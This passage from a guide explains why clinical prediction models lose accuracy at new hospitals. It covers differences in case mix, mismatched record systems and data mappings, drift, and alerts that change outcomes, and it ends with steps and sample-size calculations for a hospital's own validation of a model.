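A model's AUROC can fall even if every risk it predicts is correct. This is easiest to show with log-odds. A risk p has log-odds of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so a risk of 50% becomes 0, a risk of 10% becomes −2.2 and a risk of 1% becomes −4.6. Suppose the log-odds form a bell curve (a normal distribution) among patients who develop sepsis and another among those who do not, and both curves have the standard deviation s. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the AUROC from these assumptions:

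1. Take one patient at random from each group and subtract one score from the other. The difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is D, the distance between the two groups' averages, and its standard deviation is s√2.
2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(D ÷ s√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, the function found in statistical tables.
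3. If the predicted risks are correct, D equals s². Each extra unit of log-odds has to mean a real increase of one unit in the patient's log-odds, and with two bell curves of equal width this happens only when their averages are s² apart.
4. Putting s² in place of D gives AUROC = Φ(s ÷ √2).

The AUROC here depends only on the spread, s, and not on the outcome rate. If s is 1.35, the AUROC is Φ(0.95), or 0.83, the figure on the vendor's sheet. If s is 1.0, it is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

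The table compares two hospitals with these spreads. Both have a sepsis rate of 7% and run the same model, which predicts every patient's risk correctly. The alert sounds at a predicted risk of 10%.

| | Varied patients (s = 1.35) | Similar patients (s = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Median predicted risk, patients with sepsis | 16% | 11% |
| Median predicted risk, patients without sepsis | 3% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.76 |
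| Sensitivity | 65% | 54% |
| Specificity | 83% | 81% |

The second hospital would find that the model misses nearly half its cases and ranks patients less accurately than the vendor reported. This would happen because its patients have fewer of the obvious differences that make ranking easy, not because the model is faulty or the vendor exaggerated. Retraining the same kind of model on the same inputs would not help, because the model's risk estimates are already correct and so rank the patients as well as those inputs allow.

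Real scores do not form perfect bell curves, but the formula can still be fairly accurate when they deviate somewhat. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on data from 9,298 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks. For a 33-input model predicting death within 30 days, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, compared with a measured value of 0.853. For a model using only age, whose distribution was further from a bell curve, it gave 0.790, compared with a measured 0.759. In simulations, the formula was least accurate for strongly skewed data and for AUROCs above 0.8 to 0.9. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to estimate the spread of patients' risks from a published AUROC.

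### How much of the loss comes from the patients

The external validation of 104 cardiovascular models described earlier gives some idea of how large this effect is in practice. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and Van Calster and colleagues report a median of 0.68 after adjusting for differences in patient characteristics. They conclude that about a third of the loss (0.04 of 0.12) occurred because the validation patients were more similar to one another.

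The share may have been larger. OHDSI (2021), an international network of health data researchers, published slides from what appears to be the same project, covering 108 models and giving the same three medians. The slides label the 0.68 "model-based", which means it is the AUROC a model would have among the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. On this reading, the patients account for the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, about two thirds of the total loss, and the models account for the remaining fall to 0.64.

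The slides' breakdown agrees. It expresses each loss as a share of the AUROC's distance above 0.5, the level of chance. On average, the models lost 46% of their ability to rank patients. Case mix removed 27%, and the models' own faults removed another 20% of what was left. The losses varied widely between models. The second reading depends on the slides' labels, but those labels clearly identify which comparison measures case mix.

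On both readings, part of the loss in performance is due to the models themselves. The median calibration slope in the slides was 0.64. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A difference in case mix alone would not make predictions too extreme if the prognostic model was initially well calibrated.

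### Easy cases at Mass General Brigham

The opposite happens when a test includes many patients who are easy to rank. Dutta and colleagues broke down their results by how patients arrived and whether the hospital admitted them. The table uses the Sepsis-3 definition and leaves out 1,397 obstetric admissions, which included one case of sepsis.

| Route | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
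| Emergency visit, sent home | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Emergency visit, admitted | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The overall AUROC of 0.89 is higher than the AUROC for any of the three groups of admitted patients in the table. Most patients with sepsis were admitted through the emergency department, while most patients without it went home. About 52% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC match a sepsis patient admitted from the emergency department with someone who went home without sepsis. These pairs raise the overall AUROC because they are easy to rank, as when one patient has a failing kidney and the other has a twisted ankle.

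Only about a fifth of the pairs compare two patients who took the same route, and the model ranked about 79% of those correctly. To reach an AUROC of 0.89 overall, it must have ranked about 92% of the other pairs correctly. Another hospital that tested the same model only on admitted patients could easily find an AUROC near 0.8 and wrongly suspect a fault.

Triage categories show the same pattern. Among emergency patients who needed immediate attention, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. It rose to 0.86 and 0.88 in the next two categories and 0.95 among less urgent patients, of whom 0.1% had sepsis. Meanwhile, the AUPRC fell from 0.34 to 0.04. The model was worst at separating patients with sepsis from those without it in the most urgent group, but its alerts were most likely to be correct there.

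A hospital that wants an alert in its emergency department has to test it on all emergency patients, including those who go home, because when the score first appears, nobody knows for certain who will be admitted. Visits that end in discharge are little help in judging an alert meant for inpatient wards, so for that use the buyer should ask for the AUROC among admitted patients. The same applies to Sepsis Watch, whose high AUROCs at Summa Health also came from all emergency visits.

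### Sicker hospitals and the first Epic model

If sick patients are hard to rank, a model should do worse at hospitals that have more of them. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), a research letter by Lyons and others in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined version 1 of Epic's model at nine hospitals in one network. Its nine results, from 0.54 to 0.72, dominate the meta-analysis described earlier. According to Michigan Medicine, the data covered more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, and the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

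The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems very sick patients have. A patient on chemotherapy may have a fever, a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count with or without sepsis. The Mass General Brigham figures support this explanation. They come from version 2, so the newer model still has the problem.

Nine hospitals, however, are too few to separate the effects of the three characteristics. A hospital with a large cancer centre probably also has more patients with several illnesses and more cases of sepsis. Any of these, or some other feature of large referral hospitals, could explain the lower AUROC. The study period also fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have affected some hospitals more than others.

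A hospital cannot predict from its outcome rate alone whether the AUROC will rise or fall. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, Van Calster and colleagues report that the specialist cancer centres had a higher share of malignant tumours than the other centres and also higher AUROCs (0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93). The specialist centres may have seen more tumours that were plainly malignant, which would widen the spread of risks.

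The letter concludes that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be rarer. That follows if usefulness means ranking patients well, but a low sepsis rate also lowers the PPV. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.72 at a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, and 0.54 at one where 6% do. If scores follow bell curves and each hospital sets its threshold to catch 60% of cases, the PPV is about 4% at the first hospital and 7% at the second. The model ranks patients better at the first hospital but produces more false alerts for each true one. At the second, a flagged patient is hardly more likely to have sepsis than the average patient there, so neither hospital has a strong reason to switch the alert on.

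### When the same signs mean something else

Besides differing in how many patients are ill or how widely their risks vary, groups of patients can differ in which signs are associated with a disease, even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares nine services at a single institution, using sepsis cases that a team of specialists confirmed as they occurred. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with only 37.7% in intensive care. In some services, white cell counts and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from the others. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

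These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because a service with fewer patients will produce fewer significant results even if the associations are equally strong. But sample size does not so easily explain why scores based on fixed rules also ranked patients less well in the services where their inputs had weaker associations. The performance of machine learning models varied less between services.

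Risk factors can also differ between health systems. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, at six independent US health systems. They found that the model was likely to perform worse at a new site and attributed this to differences in risk factors between the populations.

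### The veterans' kidney model

A model's overall AUROC can hide poor performance in one group of patients, as a better-known model for acute kidney injury shows. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, built it in 2019 on the records of US veterans to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers warned that only 6.38% of the patients were women and that the model did worse for them, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*.

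The original model was not public, so Jie Cao and other University of Michigan researchers built an approximation of it. University of Michigan IHPI's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how they built it from 278,813 hospitalisations of veterans, 94% of them men, and then tested it on 165,359 hospitalisations at Michigan, where half the patients were women. For kidney injury of any severity, the AUROC was 0.82 among veterans and 0.85 at Michigan. A buyer who saw only those two figures would think the model worked at least as well on Michigan's patients as on veterans.

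The results differed for severe injury (stage 3, in which blood creatinine typically triples). The researchers also made an extended version by adding ten decision trees trained on Michigan patients to the original 160. The table gives the AUROC for severe injury.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, first version | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Michigan, first version | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Michigan, extended version | 0.86 | 0.89 |
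| Veterans, extended version | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The first version also overstated women's risk of milder injury, even though sex was one of its inputs. A narrower spread of risks could explain a low AUROC among women, but not the overstated risk, which arose because the relation between the record and the outcome had changed for these women.

Training on Michigan's more balanced data improved predictions for women at Michigan but not for women veterans, so a shortage of women in the original training data probably does not explain the model's poorer performance for women veterans. To check whether differences between the women explained it, the researchers selected a group of Michigan women that resembled the women veterans in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended version's AUROC in this group was 0.86, the same as for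 all Michigan women and far above the 0.69 for women veterans. Cao and her colleagues think differences in how veterans' hospitals treat women are the more likely cause.

That remains a guess, because the matching covered only four characteristics and the two groups could differ in others, such as the reason for admission. Also, only 94 of the women veterans' hospitalisations involved severe injury, including those used for training. University of Michigan IHPI reports that the gap between men and women veterans grew after the extension, but it only went from 0.13 to 0.14, which could easily be chance. The gap itself is much less likely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the first version was 0.65 to 0.77 for women veterans and 0.83 to 0.85 for men.

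## Differences between record systems and changes over time

Two hospitals with identical patients can still give a model different inputs because their laboratory equipment, units, codes and recording habits differ. Each hospital therefore needs a mapping, a set of rules that links the fields in its record system to the model's inputs. If a rule is wrong, the model may keep producing scores with no sign of the error.

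### One creatinine result at two hospitals

Suppose a vendor developed its model at Hospital A and sells it to Hospital B. At 06:00, a nurse at each hospital takes blood from a patient with impaired kidneys, and the laboratory measures creatinine. The two patients are equally ill, but their records differ.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Assay reading | 1.5 mg/dL | 1.6 mg/dL |
| Unit in the record | mg/dL, so 1.5 | µmol/L, so 141 |
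| Local code | One code for every creatinine test | Separate codes for the main laboratory and the bedside analyser |
| Time in the record | 06:00, when the nurse took the blood | 07:30, when the laboratory filed the result |
| Entry if there is no result | Blank | 0 |

Assays from different manufacturers can give different results for the same blood. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model may perform worse even when the new measurements are more accurate than those in its development data.

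A creatinine value in µmol/L is about 88 times the same value in mg/dL, so the mapping has to convert it. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes a project that pooled kidney patients' records, reports up to six units for creatinine in its data sources. Where a source gave no unit, the researchers inferred one from the spread of the values. According to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, units are absent or inconsistent in as many as 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

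LOINC is a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, but two hospitals that use it may still choose different codes for the same test. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, a report from German university hospitals, explains that creatinine has many LOINC codes, depending on the unit, the body fluid and the method. If a hospital used a code that was not on the researchers' list, its creatinine results counted as missing.

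A test on past data can overstate how early a model gives warning if it uses the time a sample was collected instead of the time the result was filed. For a sample collected at 06:00 and a result filed 90 minutes later, the test would give the model the result from 06:00, but the live model would not have it until 07:30. A model that runs every 15 minutes would produce five scores in between, from 06:15 to 07:15, using a result that was not yet available. The overstatement could be up to 90 minutes, which is a lot for an alert like the one at Tufts, where the median warning was two hours.

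The zero at Hospital B is also realistic. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, a study based on routine records, reports that a laboratory entry of 0 meant that no result was available. A model that treats the zero as a measured value would calculate its prediction as if the patient's kidneys were in excellent condition.

A blank can be ambiguous too. EuroSCORE II, the successor to the heart surgery model described earlier, uses the New York Heart Association class, which grades heart failure symptoms from I to IV. The model treats every patient as being in at least class I. But van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* that clinicians may leave the field empty for a patient who is not breathless. In their Dutch data, 30% of entries were blank, which could mean either that the patient had no symptoms or that nobody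 had filled in the field.

### Wrong values that look plausible

The acne study also gives an example of an error that software would not report. Some of its records stored glucose in mmol/L multiplied by ten, so an entry of 45 meant 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL, a normal fasting level. A program that expects mg/dL would read the entry as 45 mg/dL, which is dangerously low but possible, so a check for impossible values would not flag it. The whole normal fasting range, 70 to 99 mg/dL, would become 39 to 55, and the model would treat healthy patients as having low blood sugar.

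A missing code can cause similar errors. Suppose Hospital B maps only the main laboratory's creatinine code. Results from the bedside analyser then never reach the model, which substitutes a typical value. Staff use the bedside analyser when they need an answer quickly, so the patients whose results are missing are often the sickest. The missing results don't stand out, because many patients have no recent creatinine result anyway.

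Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which alerts fired wrongly or failed to fire. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included local ones, which do not carry a drug to the whole body. With such a list, an alert could count antibiotic eye drops as treatment for a bloodstream infection.

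### When the order predicts the outcome

Even if every value arrives correctly, a model can learn from the fact that someone ordered the test. Statisticians call this informative observation. The orders that reveal a suspicion of sepsis are one example, but the effect is much wider. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually take blood in the early morning so the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A test at another hour often means that someone is worried about the patient.

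*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 2018 study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber found the timing of the order more predictive than the result for 68% of the tests associated with mortality. The 86% cited earlier seems to be the share of tests in the 2018 study for which an order was associated with survival, whatever the result.

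The amount of data in a patient's record also reflects how sick the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A hospital that tests a model only on patients with complete records will therefore test it on unusually sick people.

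These patterns depend on local habits, as in the earlier example of the lactate order set, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose doctors at Hospital A order lactate only for the patients who worry them, a fifth of the total, and 20% of those patients develop sepsis, compared with 3.75% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 7%. Hospital B has the same overall rate but orders lactate for everyone on admission. A model trained at Hospital A that assigns a 20% risk to anyone with a lactate order would overstate the average risk at Hospital B almost threefold.

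### From one hospital to 204 others

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested whether such patterns remain useful at other hospitals. The models used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital and tested them on 21,682 later patients there and 43,878 patients at 204 other US hospitals.

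The simplest of the three main models mostly used each patient's latest measurements. The second added physiological trajectories, which describe how the measurements had changed and how severe and variable they were. The third added measurement patterns, such as when and how often staff took each measurement. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Inputs | Same hospital, later patients | 204 other hospitals |
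|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trajectories improved the model in both settings. Measurement patterns helped a little at the original hospital and not at all elsewhere.

Pike's main measure was log loss, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to what actually happened. Each patient who dies adds −ln(p) to a total, where p is the predicted risk of death, and each survivor adds −ln(1 − p). The log loss is this total divided by the number of patients. For a patient who dies, a prediction of 80% adds 0.22 and a prediction of 10% adds 2.30.

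At the other hospitals, adding trajectories lowered the log loss by 0.0145. Adding measurement patterns then raised it by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036), so they gave no clear benefit. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, the patterns did slight but statistically significant harm.

However, the patterns did help models trained on data from the other hospitals. When Pike trained these models on some of those hospitals and tested them on the rest, adding the patterns lowered the log loss by 0.0040. The patterns also helped when Pike tested the models at the Boston hospital, even after cutting the training group to 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that a model trained at many hospitals can learn what measurement patterns generally mean, instead of what they mean at one hospital. The study cannot prove this, because the two sets of patients differed in other ways.

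Including measurement patterns also made the models more vulnerable to gaps in the data. Removing the last 12 hours of measurements increased log loss more than removing the same number at random. The difference was 0.007 for the model with trajectories and 0.032 for the one that also had measurement patterns. A slow or interrupted data feed at a new hospital could have a similar effect.

Models based on physiological measurements do not always transfer well either. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) built a model that estimated blood pressure from 16 inputs available in both MIMIC and eICU, such as heart rate, temperature and sodium. It explained 21% of the variation in systolic pressure in MIMIC, but in eICU it did worse than predicting the average for every patient. This is weaker evidence than Pike's, because the eICU test included only the 1,060 of 5,000 patients who had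 complete data. Rusanov and colleagues' findings suggest that those patients may have been unusually ill.

### The hospital in the X-ray

Even an image can contain information about a hospital's habits. Badgeley and colleagues built the hip-fracture model described earlier, whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when they compared patients matched on personal and hospital details. They also trained models to predict those details from the X-rays. Predictions were almost perfect for the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and weaker for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79).

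A model that used only hospital details predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

A doctor who uses such a model may also count the same evidence twice. If the doctor knows the patient has just had a fall, and the score already reflects signs of the fall in the image, the score adds less than it appears to. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The simulated doctor had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used both together.

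Not every image model has this weakness. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on another group's hip-fracture model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer details to match on. A model's original AUROC does not show how much of its performance comes from the hospital's habits.

### A new record system in the same hospital

Comparisons between hospitals mix the effects of patients, staff and software. A hospital that replaces its record system provides a natural experiment, because the software changes overnight while the patients and staff stay much the same. The Boston hospital in Pike's study did this in 2008, when its intensive care units switched from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system gave every measurement a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to 220045.

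In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used 21,877 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die in the unit. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. In one version, they identified each input by its raw item number in the record system. After the hospital switched to a new record system, the old items were empty and the models had not been trained on data in the new ones.

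In the other version, clinical experts grouped the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts. Both heart rate items went into one group, and three kinds of glucose measurement went into another. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between 2003 and any later year.

| Type of model | Raw items | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
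| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping prevented about four fifths of the loss for the random forest but less for the LSTM, which still lost 0.13. Two automatic methods of combining the raw items worked less well than the experts' groups.

Most of the models with raw items did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining on the new system's data as it accumulated. GRU-D needed about two years of data before it began to improve.

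The fall of 0.29 is an extreme case, because no vendor would knowingly install a model with its inputs disconnected, but a partly wrong mapping disconnects some inputs in the same way. The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of the software. Treatments and patients changed between 2003 and 2012 too, and some of the remaining losses may come from those changes.

Shuffling all the years together before dividing the data into training and test sets, a common way of testing models, would have hidden the problem. When Nestor and colleagues did this, the random forest with raw items had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when tested on future years. With clinical concepts, the figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

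### The archive and the live feed

Most hospitals keep a research archive separate from the system that clinicians use. The archive is convenient for testing a model, but its data include later additions and corrections, while a live model has to use whatever is available at the time. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the difference at the University of Michigan in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Their model estimates each inpatient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals, and updates the estimate daily.

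Data took between a day and a week to reach the archive. For live use, the team built a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours, and ran the model in silent mode from July 2020 to June 2021. Afterwards, they extracted the same period from the archive and ran the model again. This gave them three AUROCs:

- Archive, 2019–20: 0.778
- Archive, 2020–21: 0.783
- Live feed, 2020–21: 0.767

The total loss can then be split into two parts:

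loss due to time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

loss due to infrastructure = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

total loss = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The model ranked patients slightly better a year later, but using the live feed reduced its performance by more than that gain. Without the second archive test, the team might have blamed the whole loss on the pandemic.

By contrast, changes over time caused nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two archive years, and only to 0.189 with the live feed.

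These scores are poor, although Ötles and colleagues call the calibration "fair". Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of 0.007. A model that gave everyone a risk of 40% would score about 0.163. The scores are poor partly because the team used each patient's highest daily risk.

The losses in AUROC are small and could be due to chance, since the live year had only 188 infections and the 95% confidence interval for the total loss ran from −0.033 to 0.056. The causes the team found are more informative. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the archive and the live feed, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Some differences were correctable faults in the new feed, which converted hospital location codes differently from the archive.

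Other differences between the archive and the live record came from the way hospitals work. Doctors change or cancel medication orders, so the archive shows a tidier version of the treatment than the live record did. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The name of a result can also change when the first finding leads to further tests. The team reduced the problem with medication orders by using the drugs that nurses had given instead of those that doctors had ordered. These data were more stable but arrived later.

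Any similar loss in performance for Sepsis Watch in live use at Summa Health would depend on Summa's own data feed, so the Michigan figure of 0.016 can't be used to estimate it.

### Drift

A model's performance can also change while the software stays the same, which is called drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for acute kidney injury developed on US veterans' records from 2003. Over the next nine years, the models' AUROC stayed near 0.75, but they increasingly overstated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%.

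Results from Great Britain and Ireland showed that EuroSCORE had drifted further. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers UK operations from 2002 to 2016, found the same pattern in patients in their seventies. The table compares that study with two later tests of EuroSCORE II, the version developed to correct the drift.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Predicted ÷ actual |
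|---|---|---|---|
| UK, aged 70–79, 2002 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.5 |
| UK, aged 70–79, 2016 | 10.6% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Netherlands, 2013–2019 (EuroSCORE II) | 3.4–4.2% | 1.9–3.6% | 1.1–2.0 |
| Latin American centre, coronary bypass (EuroSCORE II) | 2.9% | 6.1% | 0.5 |

In the UK, predicted risk rose because surgeons operated on patients with more risk factors, while actual deaths fell because care improved. If better care lowers everyone's risk by about the same proportion, the ranking of patients by risk barely changes, so the AUROC barely changes either.

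Van Dijk and colleagues studied 103,404 Dutch operations, grouped into three-month periods. EuroSCORE II overstated the risk in every period, but the error did not grow steadily, and the AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89. The patients changed considerably over the same time, with the share of planned operations falling from 75% to 54%. When a model's inputs change, a hospital should check the predictions rather than assume they have become worse.

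The last row is from *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, which found that EuroSCORE II understated the risk for every type of operation. No single adjustment to the model could correct both the Dutch and the Latin American results. EuroSCORE's website states that the model needs recalibration again and announces a third version.

### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of Covid-19

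Drift can also be sudden. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, including Michigan. They compared the three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after it, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
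|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the rise in the share. Even if none of the patients who were no longer there had had an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. Nurses had to deal with another 410 alerts a day during an emergency.

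The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how many of the extra alerts were false. Many Covid-19 patients were dangerously ill, so a high score may have been a correct warning. But the hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct warning about a patient with a viral infection might have prompted the wrong treatment.

### Alerts that change the outcome

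An alert that helps prevent deaths can make the model behind it look worse. Suppose a model predicts death among 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them, each with a true risk of 30%. The other 900 each have a risk of 5%. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent one in three deaths among the flagged patients.

| | Silent mode | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 30 | 20 |
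| Deaths among 900 others | 45 | 45 |
| PPV | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 31% |

The model is the same in both columns, and patients do better in the second. But an analyst who saw only the figures would conclude that the model had deteriorated and now overstated the risk by half. If the hospital then lowered the predictions to match the new death rate, some of these patients might fall below the alert threshold, and deaths that the alerts had been preventing could start to occur again.

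The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found across 18 studies that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. If the alerts caused any of that reduction, they would also distort a later test of a model that predicts death.

For a model that predicts sepsis, the distortion can go the other way, because an alert can help produce the diagnosis it appears to predict. The two effects can occur together, so a hospital cannot assume they cancel out, nor can it correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

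Retraining has the same problem as testing, because the new records include the effects of the alerts. A model trained on them could learn that patients with certain warning signs usually recover, but not that they recover because somebody intervened. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the intervention. A hospital can estimate this by comparing the patients with similar ones whose clinicians did not see the alert, as MetroHealth's emergency department did.

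## Running the check on local records

The best time to test a model is before the hospital switches on its alerts, because clinicians' responses to the alerts may change the outcomes used to judge the model. The table lists the steps in order. An analyst does most of the computing, but every step also needs a decision from the domain expert, the clinician or clinical informatician who knows how the hospital works.

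| Step | What the domain expert decides |
|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use | Who receives the alert and what that person will do |
| 2. Write the analysis plan and acceptance limits | How many false alerts staff can handle and how many missed cases are tolerable |
| 3. Select consecutive patients | Which patients the alert will cover and which exclusions make clinical sense |
| 4. Map and spot-check the inputs | Which local field holds each input and what a blank means |
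| 5. Compare the scores with the vendor's software | Which unusual patients to include among the test cases |
| 6. Compute the outcomes and review charts | Whether the patients counted as cases really had the condition |
| 7. Analyse the results | Which subgroups matter and whether an odd result has a clinical explanation |
| 8. Run the model in silent mode | Whether the alerts would have reached the right person in time |
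| 9. Report the test | Whether the report describes the hospital's practice accurately |

### The plan and the acceptance limits

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging prediction models and the studies that test them, advises assessors to begin by defining the population, the model, its comparator, the outcome, the timing, and the setting and intended use. For a sepsis alert, the analyst might write that the software will alert the charge nurse when an adult inpatient's score first reaches 25, and that the nurse will examine the patient within 15 minutes. The comparator is whatever the hospital does now, such as adding up points for abnormal vital signs. The analyst should test that method on the same patients, because the model's performance figures alone don't show whether it improves on current practice.

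The plan then sets the unit of analysis, the outcome definition, the threshold, any muting rule, the exclusions and the subgroups. Three sepsis definitions and three ways of counting (per encounter, and per prediction at two horizons) alone give nine AUROCs for one model. An analyst who sees all nine before choosing can pick the one that supports a decision the hospital has already made. Van Calster and colleagues call this "performance hacking" and recommend publishing protocols in advance. A hospital that does not intend to publish can date its plan and file it with the committee that will decide on the model.

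Acceptance limits belong in the same document. One common shortcut is to accept a model if the 95% confidence interval for the local AUROC includes the original figure. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for this rule, which also favours small tests, since a smaller sample gives a wider interval. Limits are more useful if they describe what staff and patients will experience, for example:

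- The model flags at least 50% of sepsis cases before the first antibiotic order.
- Staff check no more than eight flagged patients for each one who has sepsis.
- The alert fires no more than ten times a day across the hospital.

The right numbers depend on staffing and on what the alert triggers, so the domain expert has to settle them with the nurses and doctors who will respond.

The plan should also include a rule for handling uncertainty. One option is to accept the model on a given measure if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the limit, reject it if the whole interval is on the wrong side, and otherwise collect more data. Suppose the model flags 56% of cases. With 369 cases in the test, the interval is 51% to 61%, so the model meets the 50% limit. With 100 cases, the interval is 46% to 66%, so the hospital would need to collect more data.

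### How many patients the test needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculate the sample size needed to estimate each of several measures as precisely as the analyst wants, and use the largest.

The simplest calculation concerns the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number the model predicted. For n patients and an outcome rate φ (phi), the standard error of its logarithm is:

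SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ) ÷ (nφ))

Suppose 3% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis. With 2,500 patients, there are 75 cases (nφ), and the standard error is √(0.97 ÷ 75), or 0.114. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.223. If the true ratio is 1, the 95% interval runs from e^−0.223 to e^0.223, or 0.80 to 1.25.

Sensitivity needs many more patients, because only those with sepsis count towards it. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital needs:

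cases = 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 1.96)² = 369

At an outcome rate of 3%, that means 12,300 patients.

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for other measures. The table applies them to the same hospital.

| Measure and expected value | 95% interval wanted | Patients | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 15% | ± 5 points | 1,630 | 49 |
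| AUROC of 0.83 | ± 0.05 | 2,230 | 67 |
| O/E of 1 | 0.80 to 1.25 | 2,500 | 75 |
| Calibration slope of 1 | ± 0.15 | 4,050 | 122 |
| Sensitivity of 60% | ± 5 points | 12,300 | 369 |

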